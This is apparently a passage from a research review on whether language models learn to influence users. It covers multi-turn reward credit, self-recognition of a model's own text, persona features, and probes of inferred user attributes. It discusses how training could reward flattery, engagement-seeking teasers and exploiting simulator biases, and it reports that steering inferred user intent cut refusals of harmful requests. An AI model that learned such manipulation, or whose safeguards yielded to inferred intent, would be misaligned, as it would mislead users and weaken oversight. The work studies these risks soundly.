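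Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The next learner to arrive in a copy then benefits from what the previous one did. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means a cooperator raises a rival's score instead of its own. Swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to near the baseline in both unit tests, though with ten learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also worked in every Q-learning run.

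Swapping failed in the news simulation. It made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the copies of the site had diverged, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another. This is a serious limitation, because conversations and users also differ from one another. Even a remedy that worked would only remove a reason to change users, without giving the learner a reason to leave them as they are.

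### Training on one turn at a time

The transcripts are fixed during a supervised fine-tuning run, so the model's replies cannot change its inputs and there is no data term. If a developer trains each release on conversations with the previous one, the process becomes repeated retraining. The model's behavior may drift a long way over successive releases, but training does not credit a reply for the user message that followed it.

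A developer's choice of which version to keep can restore the reward for changing a model's own inputs. Suppose a company releases several versions and keeps whichever has the longest conversations. If each user stays with one version for a month, a version that makes people more talkative gets the benefit, as under population-based training. If users get a random version in every conversation, the other versions share the benefit, as under context swapping. So how the company assigns users to versions can affect whether the test reveals the incentive, even if the company never changes the loss.

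In single-turn preference training, a person or a reward model scores replies to a fixed prompt. The model has an incentive to please the scorer, but it isn't directly rewarded for affecting the user's next message, because no user answers during training. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why assistants tend to answer vague requests straight away instead of asking what the user meant.

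A reply's score can still depend on later turns. Chai's reward model, for example, scores a reply by predicting whether the user will write back. The Q-learning result suggests another way training could reward a model for changing its own inputs. If a developer averages users' ratings across whole conversations, a consistently flattering assistant will be rated by users it has already put in a good mood, and the average will make the latest flattery look responsible for the effect of the earlier flattery. Comparing two replies to the same prompt avoids this, because both start from the same context.

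### Credit across turns

Multi-turn reinforcement learning credits a reply with what happens afterwards. Consider a conversation with a first reply a₁, a user message u and a second reply a₂, and a reward R for the whole. Its probability is π(a₁) · P(u | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁, u), where π stands for the model's probabilities and P for the user's. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇J(θ) = E[R · (∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | a₁, u))]

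The user's probabilities drop out of the gradient because, once a₁ is fixed, the weights don't affect what the user writes. But the user's message u still affects R, and R multiplies the gradient for a₁. Training therefore makes a first reply more likely if that reply tends to produce user messages that lead to high rewards. Nobody has to model the user or compare billions of deployments, because the developer can calculate the model's probabilities exactly and sample the rest.

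Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train agents this way in *MIMESIS*. As is usual in post-training, the loss excludes the user's messages, but this doesn't remove the incentive to influence them.

Suppose a user wants a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say what to do with punctuation. The assistant can guess and write the code, or ask. A judge who reads only the first reply gives the guess 0.6 and the question 0.3. The second reply scores 1 if it delivers what the user wanted and 0 otherwise. After a guess, the second reply succeeds half the time on average, because users struggle to say what they want changed when the guess was wrong or unexplained. After a question, users answer it and the second reply succeeds 90% of the time.

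| First reply | Score on turn 1 | Expected score on turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Guessing scores higher on the first turn, but asking a question scores higher over both turns combined. If the developer multiplies the second turn's score by a discount γ, the expected total changes at a rate of −0.3 + 0.4γ as the probability of asking increases. This rate is −0.3 when only the first turn counts (γ = 0) and +0.1 when both count fully (γ = 1), so training favors asking only when γ is above 0.75.

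The whole 0.4 gain comes from the user's answer. If users ignored questions, the second reply would succeed half the time whether the model asked or guessed, so the gain would vanish and training would go back to favouring guessing. A model that learned to ask from this reward would therefore pass the retraining version of the counterfactual test, so its question counts as learned influence, though of a welcome kind. But if the second score recorded whether the user sent another message, and a teaser raised the chance of that from 0.5 to 0.9, the arithmetic would be the same and the model would learn to use teasers.

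### CollabLLM's reward

Wu and colleagues built a full-scale version of the benign case. To score a candidate reply, their system continues the conversation several times with a simulated user that has a hidden goal, and averages the reward of the resulting conversations:

MR(reply) = E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future)]

The simulation covers a window of at most w future turns. The reward R is the sum of success at the user's task, a penalty for the number of tokens the user must read and write, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

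One of their examples resembles the worked case. A user asks for a function to tokenize a text file. One reply gives code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks the user about these choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. Scoring only task success gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The forward-looking reward is much higher for the question, especially with windows of two or three turns.

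Wu and colleagues trained models on this reward, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, and the models beat the best baselines by an average of 18.5% on task measures in simulated conversations. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. If the model had merely learned to keep people talking, they should have spent more time.

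The trained model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. On a question-answering benchmark it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the base model. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Part of this habit may not depend on users' answers. Even without simulated future turns, the combined reward was slightly higher for the question because it was short and interactive. That part would survive retraining with users who ignore questions, so it would not count as learned influence. The question's larger advantage when future turns were simulated probably would count. Repeating the training with simulated users who never answer would show how much of the habit comes from each source.

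### Which reply earned the reward?

When a conversation succeeds, it isn't obvious which replies helped. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs several conversations on the same task and gives every assistant token in a conversation the same credit, which is the conversation's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A helpful question therefore gets the same credit as a blunder that the assistant repaired later in the same conversation.

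*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of crediting each turn in a conversation, including "reward-to-go", which credits turn t with r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … In one of its games, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, and its questions earn no reward but narrow down the answer. Crediting each turn only with its own reward left most turns with none, and training quickly collapsed. A developer who wants a competent conversational agent therefore has a practical reason to reward effects on later turns, despite any risks.

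Another of their games rewards the agent directly for changing a simulated user's attitude with arguments. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 on it before this training. After imitation training and then reinforcement learning on several games, versions trained with different credit rules scored between 0.45 and 0.58. The imitation stage may account for some of that gain.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the user's next message as a reward. A simulated customer privately labels each of its messages. The agent's preceding turn earns +1 if the customer confirms, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, and −1 if the customer challenges it, asks for clarification or changes the goal. The method adds this signal, at reduced weight, to the reward for completing the task. Average success across nine customer-service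 benchmarks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In a separate ablation run, randomising the reactions or attaching them to the wrong turn erased the gain, so the improvement depended on crediting the turn just before the reaction.

The share of favourable reactions rose from 70% in the first 40 training steps to 83% in the last 40. The agents were also completing more tasks by then, and a customer whose phone now works has good reason to confirm it, so the rise doesn't show that the agents had learned to seek approval for its own sake. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight on reactions because an agent might otherwise exploit the simulator's biases or mislabelled messages. They say the limit reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

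Most of this training uses simulated users, so the model learns what works on a simulator. Phan and colleagues report that the same agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people but 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the customer. By contrast, Qian and colleagues' agents did better at the guessing game with people, who volunteered hints that the simulator did not. The 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.61 with the simulator to 0.78 with people. A reply that reliably gets a useful answer from a simulator may therefore affect a person differently, even when training has fully revealed the incentive to get that answer.

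## Do models know who is speaking and which words are their own?

A model can learn how its replies affect people only if it distinguishes its own words from everyone else's. A user's statement that a shop closes at six is evidence about the shop, but the model's own guess that it does is not, even though the two look much the same in the context. A model that treats its own words as evidence about the world will draw false conclusions and base later ones on them.

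In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers.

### The prize and the frog

Their minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Θ is the number of the box with the prize, A is the box that someone opens, and O is what they find (+1 for the prize, −1 for the frog). The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew where the prize was and opened that box. The records show A and O but not Θ.

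As a predictor, the model does well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right, because this expert never opens the wrong box.

When the model chooses instead of the expert, it has no information about where the prize is, so it samples from its own prediction of the expert's choice, which is equivalent to tossing a coin. If it gets box 1 and then conditions on A = 1 as before, the same formula assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to that box instead, but whichever box it picks will contain a frog half the time.

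The formula fails because the location of the prize caused the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's. The model should treat its choice as an intervention, written do(A = 1), which means that something outside the usual causes set the value. An intervention carries no information about what came before it, so P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) stays at ½, and

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

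The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

When the evidence is less certain, the error can persist after a correction. Suppose a restaurant serves either burgers or tacos, and the two are equally likely. In the training transcripts, staff name the right dish 90% of the time, and customers who have glimpsed the menu name it 80% of the time. A model that hasn't seen the menu guesses burgers, and a customer answers that it's tacos. If the model counts its own guess as a staff member's statement, burgers get a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and tacos 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it still gives burgers a 69% chance. If it doesn't count its guess as evidence, the weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance of burgers falls to 20%.

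The problem disappears if the model can see Θ before it acts, or if earlier messages contain enough information to reveal it. For example, an assistant with the menu in its context will reach the same conclusion whether or not it treats its own statement as evidence. The remedy also depends on whether the action causes the fact in question. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice would be good evidence of the prize's location. Similarly, an assistant that writes "I'll call the file notes.txt" can treat its statement as evidence of the file's name, because writing the name determines it.

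### How a model reacts to its own text

The markers in a chat show which slot a text fills, not who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether models react to who wrote the text. They had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how to make good coffee, and then had each model read all the answers. At each token, they measured the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when the model is confident.

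Every model was most confident when reading its own answers. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this was true whether the answers were in the assistant slot, in the user slot or outside any chat template, though the gap was largest in the assistant slot. The base versions of Llama and OLMo-3 showed almost no gap. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

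When the researchers told all five models to be pirates, each was still most confident on its own pirate prose. In a test of only Llama with eight personas, the model was more confident when the persona reading the text matched the one that had written it, and most confident when both were the default Assistant.

This might be recognition, or it might be something simpler. A model's own text contains few tokens that surprise it, and perhaps low surprise is enough to make it confident. To check, the researchers took a fixed context, added a single token with surprise S, and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly followed a straight line:

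(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar in base and chat models, so surprising tokens made both less confident. The constant β was near zero in the base model, and also in the chat model when it read web text. Under chat formatting, the chat model's β was strongly negative, so the model grew more confident even when the new token was exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing Llama's activations (the numbers passing through the network) along the direction that tracks surprise changed its entropy, so the surprise signal at least partly causes the changes in entropy.

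A running tally of surprise could therefore produce much of the effect without any notion of self. Such a tally less easily explains what happened when Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced Llama's assistant turns with another model's, keeping the model and chat format fixed. The directions in which Llama encodes surprise and entropy for those turns were nearly perpendicular to the ones it uses for its own. So something in the network responds to whose text it is. But pushing activations along the own-text entropy directions barely changed Llama's confidence, and they leave open how the network distinguishes its own text from another model's.

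The chat model also settles on content before it writes anything. When asked 50 times to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", it kept choosing the same few foods, while the base model ranged more widely. The same was true of sports, inventions and five other subjects. The researchers then started the chat model's answer for it with words such as "Haggis is", which it had written when asked to describe haggis. The chat model was less confident about the rest of the answer when these words followed the open request than when they followed the request for haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect. Because the words were the same in both cases, their style can't explain the chat model's reaction. Most likely, it was going to write about a different food.

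### Noticing inserted words

These reactions show up only in the probabilities. In another test, Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening of its answer and, once the answer was complete, asked whether they had. In five of the eight subjects, Llama reliably spotted short insertions.

To find out what the verdict depends on, the researchers edited the model's cache. For each token it reads, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens without rereading the earlier text. The researchers replaced the entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis" and left the answer unchanged. When Llama had freely written about another food, this could make it wrongly report that someone had tampered with its answer. That worked in all eight subjects for at least one choice of when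 to make the swap. When the answer did begin with inserted words about haggis, the swap made Llama much less likely to report them. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 across the five subjects to below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before Llama began its analysis. So Llama seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. It does not use the surprise signal for this. The part of the swap's effect along the surprise and entropy directions did not change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole change.

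Still, overwriting the cache changes both the information Llama has about the request and any plan stored there. An answer about pizza looks odd after a request for haggis, whoever wrote it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model consults a stored intention or works out afresh what it would have answered.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closer to separating these. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial with the same text, but added the model's own activation pattern for "bread" while it processed the original sentence. The model now often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason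 for having thought of bread.

Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern later, during the question about whether the word was an accident. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its internal state before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly of the models tested. Lindsey cautions that such abilities are highly unreliable, and nobody adds activation patterns to a model in ordinary use.

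*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models notice inserted text without such help. The researchers used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether all the assistant's words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of the insertions, with no false alarms. Its rate was lowest when the inserted text was a complete earlier message, which is the case that matters most in a long conversation. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

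Claude often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as not its own. This may be tacit recognition, but a model with a stable preference for indie games would return to them no matter who had praised blockbusters. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their own view.

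In longer transcripts, models used whatever clues were available to judge which words were their own. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers. In a more controlled test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in fixed conversations. When asked about the replacements, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on the replaced turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

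### A mixed record

Researchers have also tested self-recognition outside conversations by showing a model a text and asking whether the model wrote it. Several early tests found that models could recognise their own writing. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that several models could pick out their own summaries without special training. Ackerman and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recognise its own text across a range of tasks, while its base version did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's activations that they could use to make it claim or deny having written a text.

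Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no evidence that models can recognize their own writing. Ten chat models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model then judged whether it had written each text. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, but always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts.

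*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) suggests why the results differ. The study showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries and measured the probability it gave to having written each one. The model gave its own summaries 0.85 to 0.88 and human ones almost zero, but it gave summaries by its own base model about the same probability as its own. The default Assistant also gave only 0.05 to summaries the same network had written as a pirate, compared with 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian. Llama seems to recognise text that sounds like the Assistant. That would be enough to distinguish its summaries from a journalist's, but would help much less in telling apart ten chatbots that all write like assistants.

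G. then had Llama play each of 22 characters and judge whether it had written various texts. The results were asymmetric. As a pirate, it gave an average probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 that it had written the pirate's. For characters far from the Assistant, the best predictor of claiming a text was how much more confident the character was than the Assistant when reading it. Using any other character in place of the Assistant gave worse predictions. One possible explanation is that the pirate claims texts that the Assistant couldn't have written, such as the dragon's summaries. The evidence for this is correlational, with about 30 summaries per character.

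A model may encode who wrote a text even when it fails to report it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied the easier question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, using German texts and six open-weight models in base and post-trained versions. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's activations, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On average, post-training made the answers worse at telling the texts apart. Laubrock also cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which reports that a model encodes whether it wrote a text itself but fails to report this.

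In Laubrock's pilot work, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own chat messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with a score of 0.69 to 0.90 on the same scale as before, depending on the prompt. Claude could partly tell the messages apart but used a very high threshold for calling one AI-written. A similar reluctance to claim authorship may have hidden some ability in Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no test, where GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. That reluctance can't explain the failure to pick the author from a list, since that question forces a choice.

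*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 out of 100 on all 15. People in a pilot test scored 100% on self-recognition. Most of the models in these studies are now at least a generation old, and the larger ones usually did better, so current models may recognise their own text more often.

### How networks represent the speaker

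To know who is speaking, a model that plays a janitor or writes a story has to keep track of whose voice it is producing, as well as which words are its own.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for this in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model. They collected 42,500 samples in which the model answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a formal tone. Amplifying or suppressing a feature shows how it affects the output.

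The roleplay characters were built largely on the Assistant. It and the characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features at the early, middle and late layers studied, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every character, including the dog. Features that set the characters apart appeared mostly in later layers.

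These counts don't measure how much all the speakers share, because the researchers discarded features that were about equally active everywhere. The roleplay and Assistant samples also used largely the same user messages, while the stories came from different requests, which probably accounts for some of the overlap between roleplay and Assistant. The causal evidence is stronger. Suppressing two features that were active in roleplay and stories made the model step back from the character and comment on how it would play the part. These features help produce a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode.

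One of those two features was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant samples, but in 23% of samples where the user expressed stress and 16.2% of samples where the user expressed anger. In some of these cases the Assistant's replies became theatrical, though nobody had asked for a performance. Gemma entered this state immediately, whereas Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. So a user's messages can change the kind of speaker the network produces, even when the slot and the instructions stay the same.

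Networks also have a direction for the user's role. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 720 real conversations to Qwen 3.5 9B and had it reflect on each one twice, first as the user and then as the assistant. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations of the assistant reflections from those of the user reflections. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so most of the activity related to its topic cancels out.

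Adding this vector while the model wrote a request made the request shorter and more casual. On a five-point scale of how much a message resembled a real user's, the average score rose from 1.51 to 3.76, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 1.05. A request for help with furniture was two plain sentences with the vector added and a paragraph of assembly instructions with it subtracted. The vector also correlated negatively, though modestly, with most of the 20 traits associated with assistants, such as being accommodating and cooperative. Other researchers have found a comparable direction, called the Assistant Axis, for the default persona.

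When a model plays the user over 20 to 40 messages, its activation along the user direction falls as the turns accumulate. This drift back towards the Assistant may partly explain why agents did better with simulated customers than with people in the trials described earlier. But stronger steering is not a simple fix. With it, the model predicted that the user would give up in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but named the right moment in at most 5.9% of them. Jeong and colleagues built the vector from what the model writes when told to take a role, so it shows how the model speaks as a user more clearly than how it identifies one when reading.

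A model can misidentify who is speaking even when the role markers are correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that writing style can outweigh the markers.

### From recognising a message to foreseeing its effect

A model could recognise its own text without being able to foresee the effect of a message, or the reverse. Recognising its own text requires it to compare a message with what it would have written, while foreseeing an effect requires it to compare the replies that different messages would get. A model could therefore identify all of its own text and still expect the same reply to a joke as to an insult. A base model shows little sign of recognising its own text, but it trains on many dialogues, which should teach it how people respond to jokes and insults.

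Recognition can still make such predictions more accurate. In the earlier example, a quarrel caused both the blunt question and the angry reply in the transcripts. A model that takes into account that it chose to ask its own blunt question, when no quarrel had led to it, should expect a milder reply. This is the prize-or-frog correction, with the quarrel as the hidden cause. If the quarrel were visible in the transcripts, the model could learn to allow for it without knowing who wrote the question.

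It isn't clear that models use recognition this way. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's own words make it more confident about what comes next, whereas Ortega and colleagues' correction requires that those words leave its beliefs about hidden facts unchanged. These are compatible if the extra confidence concerns only the model's own next words, which it largely determines. But the entropy of those words also reflects what the model takes to be true, and the experiments didn't separate confidence about its next words from confidence about facts. A chatbot that keeps writing about cheeseburgers with growing confidence might be following its plan, or it might be treating its own words as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

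A direct test would ask a model to guess a fact it can't know, then measure whether guessing changes the probability it assigns to that answer. The researcher could compare this with the effect of the same guess from a user, and of another model's guess that the application inserts in the assistant slot. If the model treats its words as interventions, its own guess should not change the probability. If it identifies its own words only by the slot, the inserted guess should have just as little effect, even when the other model had seen the answer.

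## Do models build a picture of the user and foresee the next reply?

To choose a message for its effect, a model needs some way of telling how the user will respond. It could help to infer things about the user, such as age, mood or purpose, and to anticipate how that person will react to a particular reply. A model could have either ability without the other. It might infer that a user is a retired teacher but be unable to predict whether she would welcome a joke, or it might encode nothing about this user but still predict that people usually answer direct questions.

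### Reading attributes from activations

Researchers usually look for a user model with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations x at one point in the network and computes p = σ(θ·x), where θ is a list of weights fitted to labelled examples and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe can predict whether the user is a teenager, the activations contain that information. In steering, researchers add a multiple N of some direction v to the activations, giving x + Nv, and check whether the replies change.

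Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a picture of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model that is now several generations old. They found no suitable conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model generate 13,900. They added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained probes to predict the user's attributes from the activations at the last token. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

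They then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' predictions during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the predictions of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But every participant had a university degree, and 17 of the 19 were under 35. Assuming nobody was over 64, a dashboard that always displayed "adult woman with a college education" would have done better, scoring about 86%.

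The high accuracy on invented conversations has a simpler explanation too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input. The share of the available headroom that the probe recovers is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the dashboard's attributes, Garg's baseline was a classifier that used only n-grams, short sequences taken from the conversation's text. It scored 92% to 98%, and every probe trained on the appended sentence scored within the classifier's 95% confidence interval. The classifier did equally well with the user's messages alone. These results make sense because the conversations were invented following instructions to make the attribute show.

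Probe accuracy rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would also rise if the network merely gathered telltale words. A probe on the last token can use only what the network has already carried there from earlier tokens, and by the deeper layers there have been more chances to carry it.

Probes for whether a statement is true did far better than the floor in Garg's comparison. After training on comparisons of numbers, they were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the floor was 49%, so they recovered 94% of the headroom. For user attributes, the floor fell to between 76% and 90% when the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's. A probe that kept its accuracy across that change would be better evidence of a user model. Garg concludes that the published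 accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

### What steering still supports

Garg's comparison doesn't test whether a model uses the information, so it doesn't contradict the steering results. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered the model towards opposite kinds of user. GPT-4 then tried to match the two replies to the two users. It succeeded on 28 to 30 of the questions when the steering directions came from probes trained at the end of the user's last message. The probes that read attributes best gave weaker steering, with 24 to 28 successes. Some effects were less obvious. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model offered direct and connecting flights before steering, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

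LLaMa2Chat therefore has directions that adjust its replies to suit different kinds of user, but it is less clear that those directions represent the user. A direction that represented cheap travel, rather than anything about the user, might have had the same effect on the Hawaii answer. Pushing the activations along a direction also doesn't show that they move that way in an ordinary chat. An anecdote from the user study offers slight evidence that the model represents the user in ordinary chats. The probe misclassified one man as a woman while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him, so the same error appeared in the probe and in the replies.

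Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, started from what a model infers about users in real conversations. One frozen copy of the model reads a conversation, and a trained matrix A compresses its activations h into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah. A second copy is given only a multiple-choice question about one of 13 user attributes, such as likely income, intent or emotional state. A second trained matrix, B, adds the user vector to that copy's activations, h′ = h + Bv. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers as the model would if it had read the conversation.

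Steering with this vector changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the raw activations and 13% for random vectors of the same size. It was not very selective, since it also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time on average.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal also depends partly on what the model infers about the user. When they shifted the inferred intent from adversarial to benign, refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random shifts and changes to the inferred gender had much less effect.

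The intent direction may partly encode how harmful the request is, since much of their data consisted of adversarial prompts. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction were also nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). A single signal for suspicious conversations would explain this similarity at least as well as four separate facts about the user.

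### How the picture changes over several rounds

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how long such inferences last. They scripted 14,000 conversations in which a user gives an introduction and then asks six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and others didn't. The topics were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group. This design separates stated attributes from stereotypes, which the dashboard's training data had mixed because its invented users often revealed an attribute through stereotypes.

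Probes identified the attributes users had stated with over 90% accuracy throughout for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was lower for OLMo 2 7B, and for age it had fallen to 67% by the end. Stereotypes also affected how the probes classified users who had stated nothing about themselves. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

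When users who said they were white discussed topics stereotypically associated with another group, the probe on Gemma predicted that group more often than white. But when asked directly about users who had not stated their group, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more of these assumptions. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, for example, Llama's story about a festival "from my culture" featured Korean street food and K-pop.

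The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because these probes were trained on explicit introductions. Similar probes that Holmov and colleagues built for Llama scored 0.99 on new explicit statements but only 0.43 at predicting what the model inferred from natural conversations. But the stories don't depend on any probe, and they show that the model's inferences affect what the user reads.

This gives an assistant an indirect way to change its own picture of the user. If it suggests a hobby, and the user tries it and asks for more advice, the new messages may change what the model infers about the user's gender or age. These experiments provide no evidence that models make suggestions for that purpose.

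### Letting the model write the user's turn

The chat template offers a simple way to test whether a model can foresee the user's next reply. After the assistant's reply, an application normally waits for the user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) instead inserted the marker that opens a user turn and let the model write that turn. They tested 11 open-weight models: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7.

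Under the paper's definition, a genuine follow-up refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. For example, after the assistant had written two cover letters, GLM-4.7 wrote as the user that the concise one was too long and asked for it to be shortened further. Repeating the original question, continuing as the assistant, writing out plans and posing a new task all count as failures. GPT-5.4-mini judged the follow-ups and agreed in 90.5% of cases with people who did not know its verdicts.

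The results for the Qwen family on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show that the ability has little to do with solving the task. Temperature controls how the software picks tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples according to the model's probabilities.

| Qwen3.5 model, by parameters | Maths accuracy (%) | Follow-ups at temperature 0 (%) | At 0.7 (%) | At 1 (%) |
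|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| 2 billion | 62.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 billion | 86.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 9 billion | 89.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 22.0 |
| 35 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 122 billion | 95.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 397 billion | 96.8 | 0.8 | 14.0 | 18.0 |

A real user who receives a correct answer to a maths problem might well leave or ask something new, so a low rate of follow-ups on GSM8K could be realistic. But the models also rarely wrote new tasks. At temperature 0, across all five benchmarks, the Qwen models repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases, which few people would do. The gpt-oss models mostly restated or checked the assistant's answer (70.2%), and GLM's most common failure was to write plans as if it were still the assistant (43.0%).

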